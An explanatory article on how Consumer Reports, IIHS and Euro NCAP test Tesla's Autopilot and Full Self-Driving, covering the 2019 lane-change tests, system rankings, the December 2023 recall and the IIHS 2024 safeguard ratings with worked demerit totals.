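# Independent testing of Tesla Autopilot by Consumer Reports, IIHS and Euro NCAP

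## What is being tested, and who tests it

Autopilot is a driver assistance system made by the US carmaker Tesla. It can steer within a lane and control speed, but the driver must watch the road and take over as soon as something goes wrong. Three outside organisations have tested it. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, drives the cars on a track and on public roads. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, scores the features meant to keep drivers attentive. Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, grades the assistance, the driver's engagement and the car's emergency backup together. Because the three organisations measure different things, they can reach different verdicts on the same car without any of them being wrong.

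### Partial automation

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, sets out the usual scale for driving automation, with six levels from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Autopilot is Level 2, partial automation. For the person in the driver's seat, the important boundary is between Level 2 and Level 3. According to PAVE's public-education handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), up to Level 2 you are driving whenever the features are on and must supervise constantly, even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering, while from Level 3 upwards you are not driving when the feature is on.

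Two features together make a car Level 2. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a speed that the driver chooses, slows to keep a set distance from a slower vehicle ahead, and speeds up again when the way is clear. Lane centering adjusts the steering to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Both work continuously, unlike automatic emergency braking (AEB), which activates briefly when a collision is imminent. Level 2 systems typically operate in free-flowing traffic on interstate-type roads in fair weather, according to SAE Update (2022), the standards body's magazine. Consumer Reports counted them as available on more than half of 2023 models (*Ford’s BlueCruise Remains CR’s Top-Rated Active Driving Assistance System*).

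The driver is still responsible for the routine tasks the system cannot do, for checking that it is doing its own tasks properly, and for being ready to take over when the car encounters something the system cannot handle, such as road construction or an emergency vehicle.

### Tesla's products

Tesla sells driver assistance under several easily confused names. Tesla's *Autopilot*, a product page, lists two parts: Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which is Tesla's name for ACC, and Autosteer, which adds lane centering. Tesla designed Autosteer for highways with a centre divider, clear lane markings and no cross-traffic. On its European site, Tesla tells owners not to use it where lane markings are faded, missing or ambiguous, or where bends are very sharp. In the current version, the car measures the torque, or twisting force, that the driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. Too little torque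 sets off escalating alerts, and a driver who repeatedly ignores them loses Autopilot for the rest of the trip. A cabin camera above the mirror also checks whether the driver is paying attention.

Navigate on Autopilot, which Tesla now calls Navigate on Autosteer, works on top of these two. It guides the car along a highway from on-ramp to off-ramp, suggesting lane changes and handling interchanges and exits. In April 2019 Tesla released an update that let drivers allow the car to change lanes without asking each time. Consumer Reports' *Tesla’s Automatic Lane Changing Requires Significant Driver Intervention* (2019) explains that the driver could still cancel a lane change by using the turn signal stalk, braking or holding the wheel in place. Tesla's current European instructions require the driver to confirm each lane change with the indicator, so how much the feature leaves to the driver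 can depend on where and when Tesla sold it.

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a separate, more capable package that also works away from highways. Tesla's *About Self-Driving*, a chapter of the owner's manual, describes a system that attempts to drive to a destination, stopping at intersections and stop signs, negotiating roundabouts, making turns, and entering and leaving highways. The same chapter states that none of these features replaces the driver. FSD is therefore also partial automation, despite its name. Tesla used to label it "Beta" and now labels it "Supervised". In Europe, the company renamed it Assisted Driving in October 2026, as Moon reported in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is now called Assisted Driving in Europe* (2026).

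Tesla no longer sells Autopilot in every market. In January 2026 it removed Autosteer from the standard equipment of new cars in the United States, leaving only Traffic-Aware Cruise Control. Electrek (2026) reported that buyers who want the car to steer itself must now subscribe to FSD at $99 a month. Edmunds' *Tesla Kills Autopilot in the United States* treats the change as the end of the Autopilot bundle there. Many older American Teslas still have both features, and Tesla still lists both as standard in Europe.

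### Why a better system can be harder to supervise

A driver on an hour's trip home on a divided highway might set the cruise control to 65 mph (105 km/h) and switch on lane centering. For the first ten minutes she keeps her hands on the wheel and watches closely, because she does not trust it yet. The car stays in the middle of the lane through every bend and drops back smoothly when a lorry pulls in ahead. After half an hour she has not made a correction, and when her phone lights up she reads the message. At that speed the car covers about 145 metres in five seconds. While she is reading, the road enters a construction zone where old and new lane lines cross. The steering may follow the wrong line, and she has to look up, work out what is happening and take the wheel before the car reaches the barrier.

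With a poorer system that drifted towards the line every couple of minutes, the same trip would have been more tiring, but she would probably have left the phone alone.

Partial automation is difficult to test because the better the car drives, the less the driver has to do, and the easier it becomes to stop supervising. Researchers use the term over-reliance for trusting the system to do more than it can. Pnina Gershon, a research scientist at MIT, told Consumer Reports that drivers often become over-reliant after a fairly short period of use, and that distracted driving is more common with the automation on. She finds this unsurprising, since automation is meant to free up drivers' attention, which they then give to other things.

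In IIHS (2022), the announcement of the institute's safeguard ratings, research scientist Alexandra Mueller said that minds wander even among drivers who understand the system's limits, because people find it harder to stay vigilant while waiting for a problem than while doing all the driving. If she is right, clearer names and better instructions would help only some drivers. The announcement also describes a fatal 2018 crash in Mountain View, California. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal crash investigator, found that the driver of a Tesla Model X was most likely distracted by a phone game when Autopilot accelerated into a highway crash attenuator, a device that cushions impacts.

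Carmakers can add features that help keep drivers engaged, which IIHS calls safeguards. The main one is driver monitoring, in which a cabin camera or a sensor in the steering wheel checks the driver's eyes, head or hands. Monitoring can detect only outward signs of attention, not whether someone is thinking about the road. Another safeguard is cooperative steering, in which lane centering stays on while the driver makes a small correction, such as giving a lorry more room. If lane centering switches off at every touch of the wheel, drivers learn not to steer while it is on.

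Jake Fisher, who runs car testing at Consumer Reports, argues that a well-designed assistance system can make driving safer, and Euro NCAP credits assistance with reducing fatigue. Whether those benefits outweigh the loss of attention depends on how people use the systems, which engineers cannot determine by examining the steering alone.

### The three testing bodies

Consumer Reports, which has evaluated cars since 1936, describes itself as a nonprofit membership organisation that accepts no advertising or sponsorship. It advises its members and car buyers generally. Most motoring publications borrow cars from manufacturers, but Consumer Reports buys every car it tests from a dealer so that it gets the version an ordinary customer would. In one recent year it spent more than $2 million on these cars. It tests about 50 cars a year at its centre in Connecticut. It also campaigns, and in 2019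 David Friedman, then its vice president of advocacy, said carmakers should be required to give the public validated evidence of safety before selling systems like Autopilot.

Consumer Reports' influence comes mainly from its overall score for each car. *What Goes Into CR's Overall Score for Cars* explains that the score combines road tests, reliability, owner satisfaction and safety, and that a model loses points if it offers adaptive cruise control with lane centering but lacks effective driver monitoring. Adding a feature that many buyers want can therefore lower a car's score. The safety part also draws on IIHS results, so the two American bodies' overall judgements of a car are not fully independent.

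IIHS is a nonprofit too, but insurers fund it. Three insurance associations founded it in 1959. According to IIHS's *Membership*, more than 100 companies now support it, and they write 94% of the premiums for private car liability insurance in the United States. Insurers pay for crashes, so they have an interest in reducing them. The institute addresses consumers, policymakers and safety professionals. Its ratings also influence carmakers, because buyers consult them. When IIHS began rating crash tests in 1995, about half of the vehicles earned one of its two lowest marks, "marginal" or "poor". Virtually every vehicle since the 2013 model year has earned "good" in that original test, according to IIHS's *Who we are*.

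Euro NCAP publishes safety ratings for European car buyers and is best known for its five-star scale. What Car?'s *What is Euro NCAP and how does it work?* describes it as a not-for-profit organisation funded by its members and European governments. Each member organisation pays for at least one car assessment a year. Euro NCAP's *The Car Selection Explained* says that manufacturers can also pay to have their own cars assessed and that the process is exactly the same in both cases. By this account, a carmaker's money can affect which models are rated but not the ratings themselves. If a model is already on sale, Euro NCAP generally buys the test cars anonymously from dealers.

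Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing* reports that around 90% of new cars sold in Europe have a valid star rating, although no law requires carmakers to take part. The pressure to do so comes from buyers. What Car? notes that a car that only just met the legal requirements would earn the equivalent of one star. Euro NCAP grades assisted driving in a separate and much smaller programme, which covered ten cars in its 2020 round.

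Consumer Reports, IIHS and Euro NCAP cannot order a recall or take a car off the road. In the United States, the power to order recalls belongs to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which had set no standard for the safeguards that IIHS scores. IIHS president David Harkey told Reuters in March 2024 that the institute wrote its own criteria because "there are no federal regulations, nor is there good consistent guidance" (republished by Carrier Management). Fortune (2024) reported that IIHS saw itself as filling a "regulatory void".

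The remark still appears to hold in December 2026. Recent US rulemaking on vehicle automation has focused on driverless vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports work on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. NHTSA's agenda entry, *View Rule* (2026), concerns ways of assessing systems that would be the sole driver of the car. That excludes Autopilot and FSD as Tesla sells them, since both require a supervising driver. The European Union has gone further on driver attention and now mandates a camera that watches the driver, as Popa noted in *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars* (2026).

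### What a test can measure

A tester can measure how well the system drives, how well it keeps the driver engaged, or whether cars that have it crash less often.

Driving ability is the easiest to observe. Engineers can take a car round a track and record how closely it keeps to the middle of the lane and how smoothly it slows behind other traffic. To test engagement, a tester deliberately looks away from the road or lets go of the wheel, and notes whether the car reacts and how soon. This shows how the car responds to staged inattention, but not how often real owners stop paying attention after six months with the car.

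Consumer Reports runs 40 tests of driving assistance in five categories: driving ability, driver engagement, ease of use, how clearly the car indicates when the system is safe to use, and what happens when a driver stops responding. IIHS rates only safeguards. Its ratings exclude, for instance, how well a car's cameras or radar identify obstacles, so a car could steer well and still be rated "poor". Euro NCAP scores driving ability as Vehicle Assistance and engagement as Driver Engagement. The lower of the two becomes the Assistance Competence score, so greater driving ability can't raise that score above the one for engagement. Euro NCAP (2020) adds a score for Safety Backup, which covers how the car responds to critical situations such as an imminent collision or an incapacitated driver.

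None of these test programmes measures real-world crashes, which the public cares about most, because that takes large numbers of cars on real roads over a long time. Among the three bodies, the closest work comes from the Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister organisation of IIHS, which collects claims data from companies covering over 85% of the US market for private car insurance. Its analysts compare claims for vehicles with and without a given feature. They found that vehicles with electronic stability control, which helps to prevent skids, had collision losses 15% to 17% lower. The method suits a feature that is always on, but it is less precise for partial automation, because analysts can know that a car has lane centering without knowing whether the driver was using it at the time of a crash.

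Tesla publishes its own crash figures and states that its cars have fewer collisions with FSD engaged than without. Drivers choose when to switch the system on and may take over when the road gets difficult, so an analyst would have to compare similar drivers on similar roads to isolate the software's effect.

### Results that go out of date

Driver assistance is mostly software, which Tesla changes through over-the-air (wireless) updates, whereas a crash-test rating describes a steel structure that stays the same for as long as the car is on the road. An update can improve the steering, change the timing of an alert, add a function, or make something worse. The lane-changing update of April 2019, for example, added a function to cars that people already owned.

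The testers acknowledge in different ways that software updates can change a system after it is tested. In 2020, Euro NCAP counted Tesla's ability to introduce improvements quickly in the company's favour. Consumer Reports revises its scores as new data arrive. In *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), IIHS warned that software updates might lead it to adjust its ratings, and noted that the Tesla software it had tested predated the recall of December 2023. It also limited each rating to the specific model tested, even where the manufacturer uses the same system name on other cars. A score for "Autopilot" therefore applies to one model running one version of the software, and an owner whose car has since updated may be using software the testers did not evaluate.

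## Consumer Reports' road and track tests

### The 2019 test of automatic lane changes

Consumer Reports tested Navigate on Autopilot twice within a year, before and after Tesla changed the software. In the first version, released in October 2018, the car changed lanes only after the driver approved the move with the turn signal (The Truth About Cars, *Consumer Reports Slams Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot Update*, 2019). Testers tried it in a Model S on public roads near their test centre in Connecticut. They were impressed by the technology but had serious concerns about how it behaved in heavy traffic, according to *CR's testers were impressed by the technology, but found some concerning limitations*, a copy of their review on a Tesla owners' forum.

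The April 2019 update let owners turn off the requirement to confirm lane changes. The requirement remained on by default, and anyone who turned it off saw a warning to keep their hands on the wheel. Owners could also choose how readily the car would change lanes to pass slower traffic. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s new Autopilot feature is dumber than human drivers*, a column by Michael Hiltzik, lists the settings as Disabled, Mild, Average and "Mad Max". On Mild, the car changed lanes only when traffic held it well below its set speed, while on Mad Max it did so after a small loss of speed.

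Consumer Reports' testers drove a Model 3 on Connecticut highways with the new option on, and published their findings on 22 May 2019. The car often cut in front of other vehicles without leaving enough space, and had particular trouble with fast traffic coming from behind. Tesla had said the three rear-facing cameras could detect fast-approaching objects better than an average driver, but the testers found the system did not seem to register an approaching car until it was relatively close. A car travelling 20 mph (32 km/h) faster than the Model 3 closes a gap of 50 metres in under six seconds, so late detection leaves little time to abandon a lane change.

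The Tesla also passed other cars on the right on divided highways with two lanes in each direction, which is illegal in Connecticut. Sometimes it stayed in the left lane after passing. Consumer Reports checked its reading of the traffic laws with several law enforcement representatives. In heavy traffic, the car hesitated to merge, and when it did, it sometimes braked for no reason, forcing the driver behind to react.

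Jake Fisher, who ran the car tests, called the system "incredibly nearsighted". It did not appear to respond to other cars' brake lights or turn signals, so the driver constantly had to think one step ahead of it. He said the system should help the driver, but Tesla had it the other way around. He compared using it to watching a child drive for the first time. David Friedman, Consumer Reports' vice president of advocacy, accused Tesla of releasing automation it had not vetted properly. He wanted carmakers to support their safety claims with simulations, track tests and road trials with trained safety drivers.

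### Tesla's reply and the missing numbers

In response, a Tesla spokesperson told Engadget that drivers were responsible for staying in control, including "safely executing lane changes". The company told CNN that owners had safely driven millions of miles with Navigate on Autopilot and that future updates would improve it. It also pointed Consumer Reports to a blog post of 3 April, which reported more than 66 million miles driven with the feature and more than 9 million successful lane changes suggested by the software.

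Those figures do little to answer the criticism. Tesla gave them in the post announcing the update, so they must come mainly from the earlier version, in which drivers approved each lane change. They also leave out how often drivers had to intervene. Hiltzik also raised a statistical objection. He put the US death rate at 1.09 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 66 million miles of ordinary driving would produce 0.7 deaths on average, with roughly an even chance of none, so a clean record over that distance could not show that the feature was safer than an average driver.

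A reviewer at Electrek who had driven several hundred miles with the feature agreed with many of the criticisms but not with the verdict. The reviewer found that it rarely needed correcting, made driving less work and twice prevented a missed exit. In the reviewer's view, it doesn't matter that the system is less competent than a human, because a human is supervising it. That argument holds for drivers who pay attention throughout, as the reviewer did. It is much weaker for drivers who come to rely on the system too much, and Tesla had just let them switch off the step in which they approved each lane change.

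Consumer Reports also left out some important numbers. Digital Trends' *Don't trust Tesla's new autonomous lane-changing feature, Consumer Reports warns* (2019) pointed out that Consumer Reports had not given the miles driven or said whether the problems arose at every automatic lane change or only at some. Readers can't compare "often" with results for the next software version or a rival's system, as they could a rate of, say, 10 interventions in 200 lane changes (5%).

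Expert drivers on public roads can find faults that a fixed protocol would miss. They meet situations that nobody thought to stage, such as a fast car coming up behind just as a slow lorry appears ahead, and they know the road rules well enough to notice an illegal pass. A few clear cases are enough to show that a fault exists, but they are weaker support for the claim that the feature was "far less competent" than a human driver, because Consumer Reports published no comparable count of human drivers' mistakes.

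### The 2016 demands and the name

Consumer Reports had been pressing Tesla for stricter supervision since 2016. That May, Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a lorry turning left in front of it. Tesla wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. In July, Consumer Reports (2016) called on Tesla to drop the name "Autopilot", which it said promoted the dangerous assumption that the car could drive itself. It also asked Tesla to disable automatic steering until the software could confirm that the driver's hands were on the wheel, to give owners clearer guidance, and to stop releasing unfinished "beta" versions of safety-critical systems to the public.

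Consumer Reports supported its demand about hands on the wheel with a test. On a long, straight road, a Model X gave no warning until more than three minutes after the tester let go of the wheel. Consumer Reports compared this with a 2015 NHTSA study in which people took between 3 and 17 seconds to regain control of a partly automated car after an alert. At 65 mph (105 km/h), a car covers roughly 90 to 490 metres in that time.

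Tesla refused, saying it based its decisions on "real-world data, not speculation by media". It reported 130 million miles on Autopilot with one confirmed death. A rate based on a single death is very uncertain, since one more death would have doubled the rate.

Critics objected to the name "Autopilot" for almost a decade. Krisher (2021) listed Consumer Reports among those who said it implied a car that drives itself, and Euro NCAP also objected to it in *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems*. Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing only when the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) threatened to suspend its licences. In December 2025 the DMV found that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" in marketing was misleading and broke state law. Tesla avoided a 30-day suspension by dropping "Autopilot", according to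 California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). InsideEVs' *Now We Know Why Tesla Killed Autopilot* suggests that the ruling also contributed to Tesla's decision to remove Autosteer from new American cars.

### Autopilot's place among its rivals

Consumer Reports first ranked driver assistance systems in October 2018, comparing four. Autopilot scored highest for capability, Electrek reported, but General Motors' (GM) Super Cruise ranked first overall. Laursen (2018) explained that Super Cruise used a camera to check whether the driver was distracted or sleepy and worked only on divided highways that GM had mapped.

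Super Cruise won again two years later, and Consumer Reports called Autopilot "a distant second" (Claims Journal, 2020). *Testing group says Tesla Autopilot slips in driver assistance ratings* (Shepardson, 2023) reported that Autopilot had dropped to seventh by January 2023. In a larger comparison that October, Autopilot placed eighth with 61 points, against 84 for Ford's BlueCruise (Autoblog, 2023).

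| Ranking | Systems compared | First place | Autopilot's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | 4 | GM Super Cruise | 2nd |
| October 2020 | 17 | GM Super Cruise | 2nd |
| January 2023 | 12 | Ford BlueCruise | 7th |
| October 2023 | 17 | Ford BlueCruise | 8th |

Autopilot fell even though its mark for capability and performance in October 2023 was 9 out of 10, the same as Teslarati reported for 2020. Only Mercedes-Benz did better in that category in 2023. Autopilot scored 3 out of 10 for keeping the driver engaged, the joint lowest of the 17 systems. It also received 5 for ease of use, 3 for making clear when it was safe to use, and 4 for dealing with an unresponsive driver. Fisher attributed the fall to Tesla adding features without changing the basic system much, while other carmakers had improved theirs.

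One of the main complaints was that Autopilot lacked cooperative steering, which BMW, Ford and Mercedes-Benz all offered. In a Tesla, even steering around a pothole switched lane centering off, and the driver had to turn it on again. Jalopnik's *Consumer Reports Explains Why Mercedes-Benz's Driver-Assistance Systems Beats Tesla's* notes that, as a result, the tug on the wheel that the car requires as proof of attention can disengage the system.

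Autopilot allowed about 30 seconds of hands-free driving before the first audible alert, long enough to travel more than half a mile on a highway. It had allowed three minutes in 2016, and Hyundai's newer system waited 2 minutes and 15 seconds. Drivers could also use Autopilot on roads with only a single line down the middle, where it often steered too close to the unmarked edge.

These rankings are more systematic than the 2019 road test because every system went through the same tests on the track and on a 50-mile (80 km) loop of public roads. The five categories do not count equally. Autopilot scored 61 out of 100, but a simple average of its marks would be 48, so capability must carry extra weight, and good steering can partly make up for poor engagement. The ranking leaves out automatic lane changes, so neither the faults of 2019 nor any later repair to that feature affects Autopilot's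 score.

Wilson, a Tesla owner writing on a forum, complained that the January 2023 ranking did not name the software version, so that "no one knows what was actually tested". This is a fair criticism, because Tesla changes its cars through wireless updates. The October 2023 ranking appears to be Consumer Reports' latest full comparison. Its testing ended that August, before Tesla changed Autopilot's warnings in a recall.

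### How driver monitoring entered the car scores

Fisher saw the same weakness in crash investigations. In one crash, the driver had not touched the steering wheel for the last 3 minutes and 41 seconds, and the National Transportation Safety Board noted distractions including coffee and a bagel. Fisher said the findings matched Consumer Reports' own testing. In April 2021, Consumer Reports showed on a closed track that a Tesla could drive on Autopilot with nobody in the driver's seat (Ott, 2021, *Tesla can be tricked to drive with no one at the wheel*).

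Tesla began using its cabin camera to monitor drivers in 2021. Consumer Reports found that the new monitoring did not keep drivers' attention on the road, since they could still use their phones with Autopilot engaged. The organisation then began adding points to a model's overall score for adequate driver monitoring, and of the five carmakers whose systems it tested, only Ford and GM earned them, according to InsideEVs. The Teslas in that test ran software version 11.0.

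Consumer Reports began deducting points for inadequate driver monitoring with the 2024 model year. It wanted a camera that checks where the driver is looking, because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel without watching the road. Kelly Funkhouser, who managed its vehicle technology testing, said that carmakers should not offer adaptive cruise control and lane centering together without adequate safeguards. IIHS later rated driver monitoring and automatic lane changes separately.

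Driver monitoring is only a small part of a car's overall score, so a Tesla can do well without excelling at it. AutoSpies' *Tesla Hits Its Best Consumer Reports Ranking Ever* (2026) reported in December that Tesla had risen to fifth of 30 brands, helped by the highest owner satisfaction. Buyers can't tell from that ranking how well Autopilot keeps them attentive.

### The recall of December 2023

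In December 2023 Tesla recalled nearly two million cars in the United States, after an NHTSA investigation of more than two years concluded that drivers could misuse Autopilot too easily. The recall covered almost every Tesla with Autosteer built up to 7 December 2023, except the Cybertruck. Tesla sent the remedy wirelessly, and its *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* told owners that the first cars would receive it on or shortly after 12 December.

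The new software made warnings easier to read and added checks when a driver switched on Autosteer and when the car was away from controlled-access highways or approaching traffic lights and stop signs. Tesla did not commit in the recall documents to blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads. Carmakers can do this with geofencing, which uses satellite positioning to restrict where a feature works.

Funkhouser tried the update on Consumer Reports' own Model S and could still use Autopilot on roads other than controlled-access highways. She told Fortune (2023) that the rest of the recall was hard to test because Tesla had been vague about the changes. She preliminarily concluded in TechYes' *Teslas autopilot fix doesnt go far enough* (2023) that the update neither prevented misuse nor dealt with the causes of inattention. Autopilot still worked when the cabin camera could not see the driver.

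The warnings also remained on the central screen, to one side of the driver's view of the road. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Updated Autopilot Still Not Safe Enough, Consumer Reports Says* highlighted this drawback from a fuller evaluation. In October 2026, Consumer Reports made a similar complaint about the wider industry, warning that complicated screens in some newer cars could distract drivers even when they only wanted to use the wipers or headlights (Broderick, 2026, *Consumer Reports warns drivers not to overrely on new car technology*).

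NHTSA came to share some of Funkhouser's doubts. It opened a review of the remedy in April 2024, and its investigators wrote to Tesla the following month that they could find no difference between the attention warnings before and after the update. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible. NHTSA's letter supports Consumer Reports' finding that the changes were too small, although neither organization measured whether the update reduced crashes.

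### Full Self-Driving

In 2020, Consumer Reports also tested each feature of Tesla's more expensive package, then sold as "Full Self-Driving Capability", in cars it already owned. Pixel Envy's *Consumer Reports Reviews Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving Capability’* quotes the testers as calling the results "mixed, to say the least". Navigate on Autopilot, part of the package, still performed inconsistently. Koetsier's *4 Ways Tesla Self-Driving ‘Falls Short’ In Consumer Reports Testing* reports that the review concluded the package was not worth its $8,000 price. William Wallace, the organisation's manager of safety policy, said that some of Tesla's beta features belonged only on a private test track.

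When Tesla released version 9 of the FSD beta in 2021, Consumer Reports objected that owners were again testing unfinished software on public roads, among people who had not agreed to take part. Its article, *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Beta Software Used on Public Roads Lacks Safeguards*, drew on owners' accounts and experts' concerns because Consumer Reports' own Model Y had not yet received the update.

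Consumer Reports has since bought a 2026 Model Y and road-tested the 2026 Model 3, whose turn-signal buttons it criticised for making drivers look down. It does not appear to have published a full test of FSD (Supervised) in 2025 or 2026, so the most recent independent evidence comes from other testers. *Tesla's Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger* (Cannon, 2026) reports that AMCI Testing, a vehicle evaluation company, drove 1,000 miles (1,600 km) with the software and found dramatic improvements in how it controlled the car. The car still often chose the wrong route or lane, and its smoothness led drivers to become less vigilant and miss sudden errors. In Edmunds' *Is Our Tesla Model Y's Full Self-Driving Tech Really Worth $8,000?*, reviewers drove a 2026 Model Y for more than 4,000 miles (6,400 km) and liked FSD, but were divided about paying $8,000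 for it.

Tesla now publishes more of the kind of evidence that Friedman asked for in 2019. Tesla's *Article 39*, an online collection of safety studies, reports over 230,000 scenario tests in six European cities, with no safety-critical events and a pass rate above 99%. Each scenario is a single encounter with a feature such as a traffic light or roundabout. Another study compares highway lane changes under FSD with manual lane changes in Teslas. Tesla expresses such comparisons as a ratio of event rates, so 0.25 would mean 75% fewer events with FSD than in the comparison group. Consumer Reports' 2019 lane-change test did not report such a rate. However, the figures in *Article 39* are Tesla's own, and outside researchers would need the underlying data to check them.

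## The IIHS safeguard ratings of 2024

On 12 March 2024 IIHS published its first ratings of the safeguards in partial driving automation systems. It tested 14 systems from nine carmakers and rated one "acceptable", two "marginal" and 11 "poor", including Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Beta). The ratings did not cover driving ability, for which Consumer Reports had given Autopilot 9 out of 10 a few months earlier.

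### How the scoring works

IIHS's test protocol, *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024), has seven categories. Under driver monitoring, a system should detect whether the driver's eyes are on the road, head is up, and hands are on the wheel or free to take it. If not, it should alert the driver within 15 seconds. Monitoring all three earns "good" and monitoring none earns "poor". A camera gets no credit for tracking eyes or head unless the car also reacts when the camera loses sight of the driver.

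To earn a "good" rating for attention reminders, a car must give two kinds of alert together, such as a sound and a message on the screen, within 10 seconds after the driver stops paying attention. By 20 seconds it must add a third kind, such as a tug on the seat belt, or begin to slow down. The limits for an "acceptable" rating are 15 and 30 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car's emergency procedures should start slowing it within 35 seconds, call for help, and prevent the automation from being restarted for the rest of the drive.

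Three categories with less weight concern the driver's part in decisions. The driver should start or confirm every lane change. ACC should not pull away by itself after a stop of two minutes or more in traffic, or if the driver is looking elsewhere. Lane centering should stay on while the driver steers within the lane. Under the remaining category, safety features, the automation should not work if the driver's seat belt is undone or if AEB or lane departure warnings are off.

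Engineers run nearly every test three times and count only the worst result. A system that catches a distracted driver nine times out of ten would pass all three runs only about 73% of the time, if the runs are independent. For lane changes, the engineers rely on the owner's manual or the manufacturer's confirmation. IIHS tests in daylight and good weather, on straight roads with clear lane lines, so the ratings do not measure how well a cabin camera monitors the driver at night.

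Every mark below "good" adds demerits. A total of 0–9 makes the overall rating "good", 10–29 "acceptable", 30–49 "marginal" and anything above 49 "poor". The last two columns below apply the weights to the marks that IIHS published for Tesla.

| Category | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor | Autopilot (calculated) | FSD Beta (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | 0 | 5 | 15 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
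| Attention reminders | 0 | 5 | 15 | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| Emergency procedures | 0 | 5 | 15 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Automated lane change | 0 | n/a | n/a | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| ACC resume | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cooperative steering | 0 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Safety features | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | | | | | 130 | 110 |

### Where Tesla lost points

IIHS tested both Tesla systems on the 2021–23 Model 3 with software version 2023.7.10. Each had five "poor" categories, more than any other system. Both were rated "poor" for driver monitoring because neither adequately tracked the driver's eyes, head or hands by IIHS's criteria, although the Model 3 has a cabin camera.

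Autopilot did not give two kinds of alert within the first 15 seconds. At 45 mph (72 km/h), the speed IIHS uses on its test track, a car covers about 300 metres in that time. FSD gave its reminders sooner, so it did better overall despite losing five points for lane changes.

FSD lost those five points because it could change lanes with no input from the driver. The only other system that did this was GM's Super Cruise. Consumer Reports had criticised the quality of Tesla's automatic lane changes in 2019, but IIHS objects to leaving the driver out of the decision, and would give a "poor" mark even to a system that changed lanes perfectly.

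Both Tesla systems also restarted ACC after a long stop or while the driver was looking away, and both switched lane centering off when the driver steered. Each passed at most three of the six safety feature tests. They did better on emergency procedures, performing two of the three that IIHS wants. In a separate IIHS field study, Autopilot slowed the car and locked the driver out of the system, so the missing procedure was probably the call for help.

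| System | IIHS rating | Demerits (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate with Advanced Drive | Acceptable | 21 |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | 45 |
| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | 46 |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 | Poor | 50 |
| BMW Active Driving Assistant Pro | Poor | 65 |
| Ford ACC with lane centering | Poor | 70 |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | 73 |
| Mercedes-Benz Distronic with steering assist | Poor | 100 |
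| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | Poor | 110 |
| Lexus Dynamic Radar Cruise Control with lane tracing | Poor | 120 |
| Volvo Pilot Assist | Poor | 125 |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | 130 |
| Genesis Smart Cruise Control with lane following | Poor | 140 |
| Genesis Highway Driving Assist 2 | Poor | 143 |

Systems with the same overall rating had very different demerit totals. Nissan's ProPILOT Assist 2.0 and the two Genesis systems were all rated "poor", but Nissan's missed "marginal" by one demerit, while the Genesis systems had nearly three times as many demerits as Nissan's. Genesis was rated "poor" in fewer categories than Tesla but had a worse total, because its failures were in heavily weighted categories. Its cars took no emergency action when the driver ignored repeated warnings.

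A "poor" mark for safety features brings 50 demerits, enough to make the overall rating "poor" regardless of the car's other marks. Ford's BlueCruise, which Consumer Reports had ranked first in October 2023, was rated "poor" for this reason, although it earned "good" for its reminders and came close to full marks for driver monitoring. Without those 50 demerits it would have had 23, an "acceptable" total. A buyer who wants to know how well a car monitors its driver can therefore learn more from the category marks than from the overall rating alone.

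Tesla's weaknesses were broader than Ford's. Even with perfect marks for safety features and driver monitoring, Autopilot would have had 50 demerits and a "poor" rating. FSD would have had 30, the lowest total that counts as "marginal".

### Objections and the missing retest

Tesla did not reply to Reuters' request for comment, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024). Mercedes-Benz replied, pointing out that the method assesses safeguards against misuse, not how well the systems perform. IIHS intended this, but it does not excuse weak safeguards, because drivers are more likely to over-rely on a system that drives well.

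GM replied that Super Cruise was meant to enhance driving and was not a safety feature. IIHS holds much the same view of partial automation in general, and says this is why the safeguards are needed.

A more serious objection for Tesla owners is that IIHS tested software from before the December 2023 recall, which changed Autopilot's warnings. If the update had earned a perfect mark for attention reminders, Autopilot's total would have improved from 130 to 100. Perfect driver monitoring as well would have improved it to 70, still well into "poor". To change the overall rating, Tesla would also have had to stop Autopilot from working with the seat belt undone or emergency braking off.

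IIHS president David Harkey said in March 2024 that the institute would test the updated system, but it does not appear to have published a result. In January 2026 IIHS's ratings page still listed only version 2023.7.10 for Tesla. The page also lists a requirement that the automation not work above 80 mph (129 km/h). The March 2024 protocol does not test this, so a newer Tesla might face a slightly harder test.

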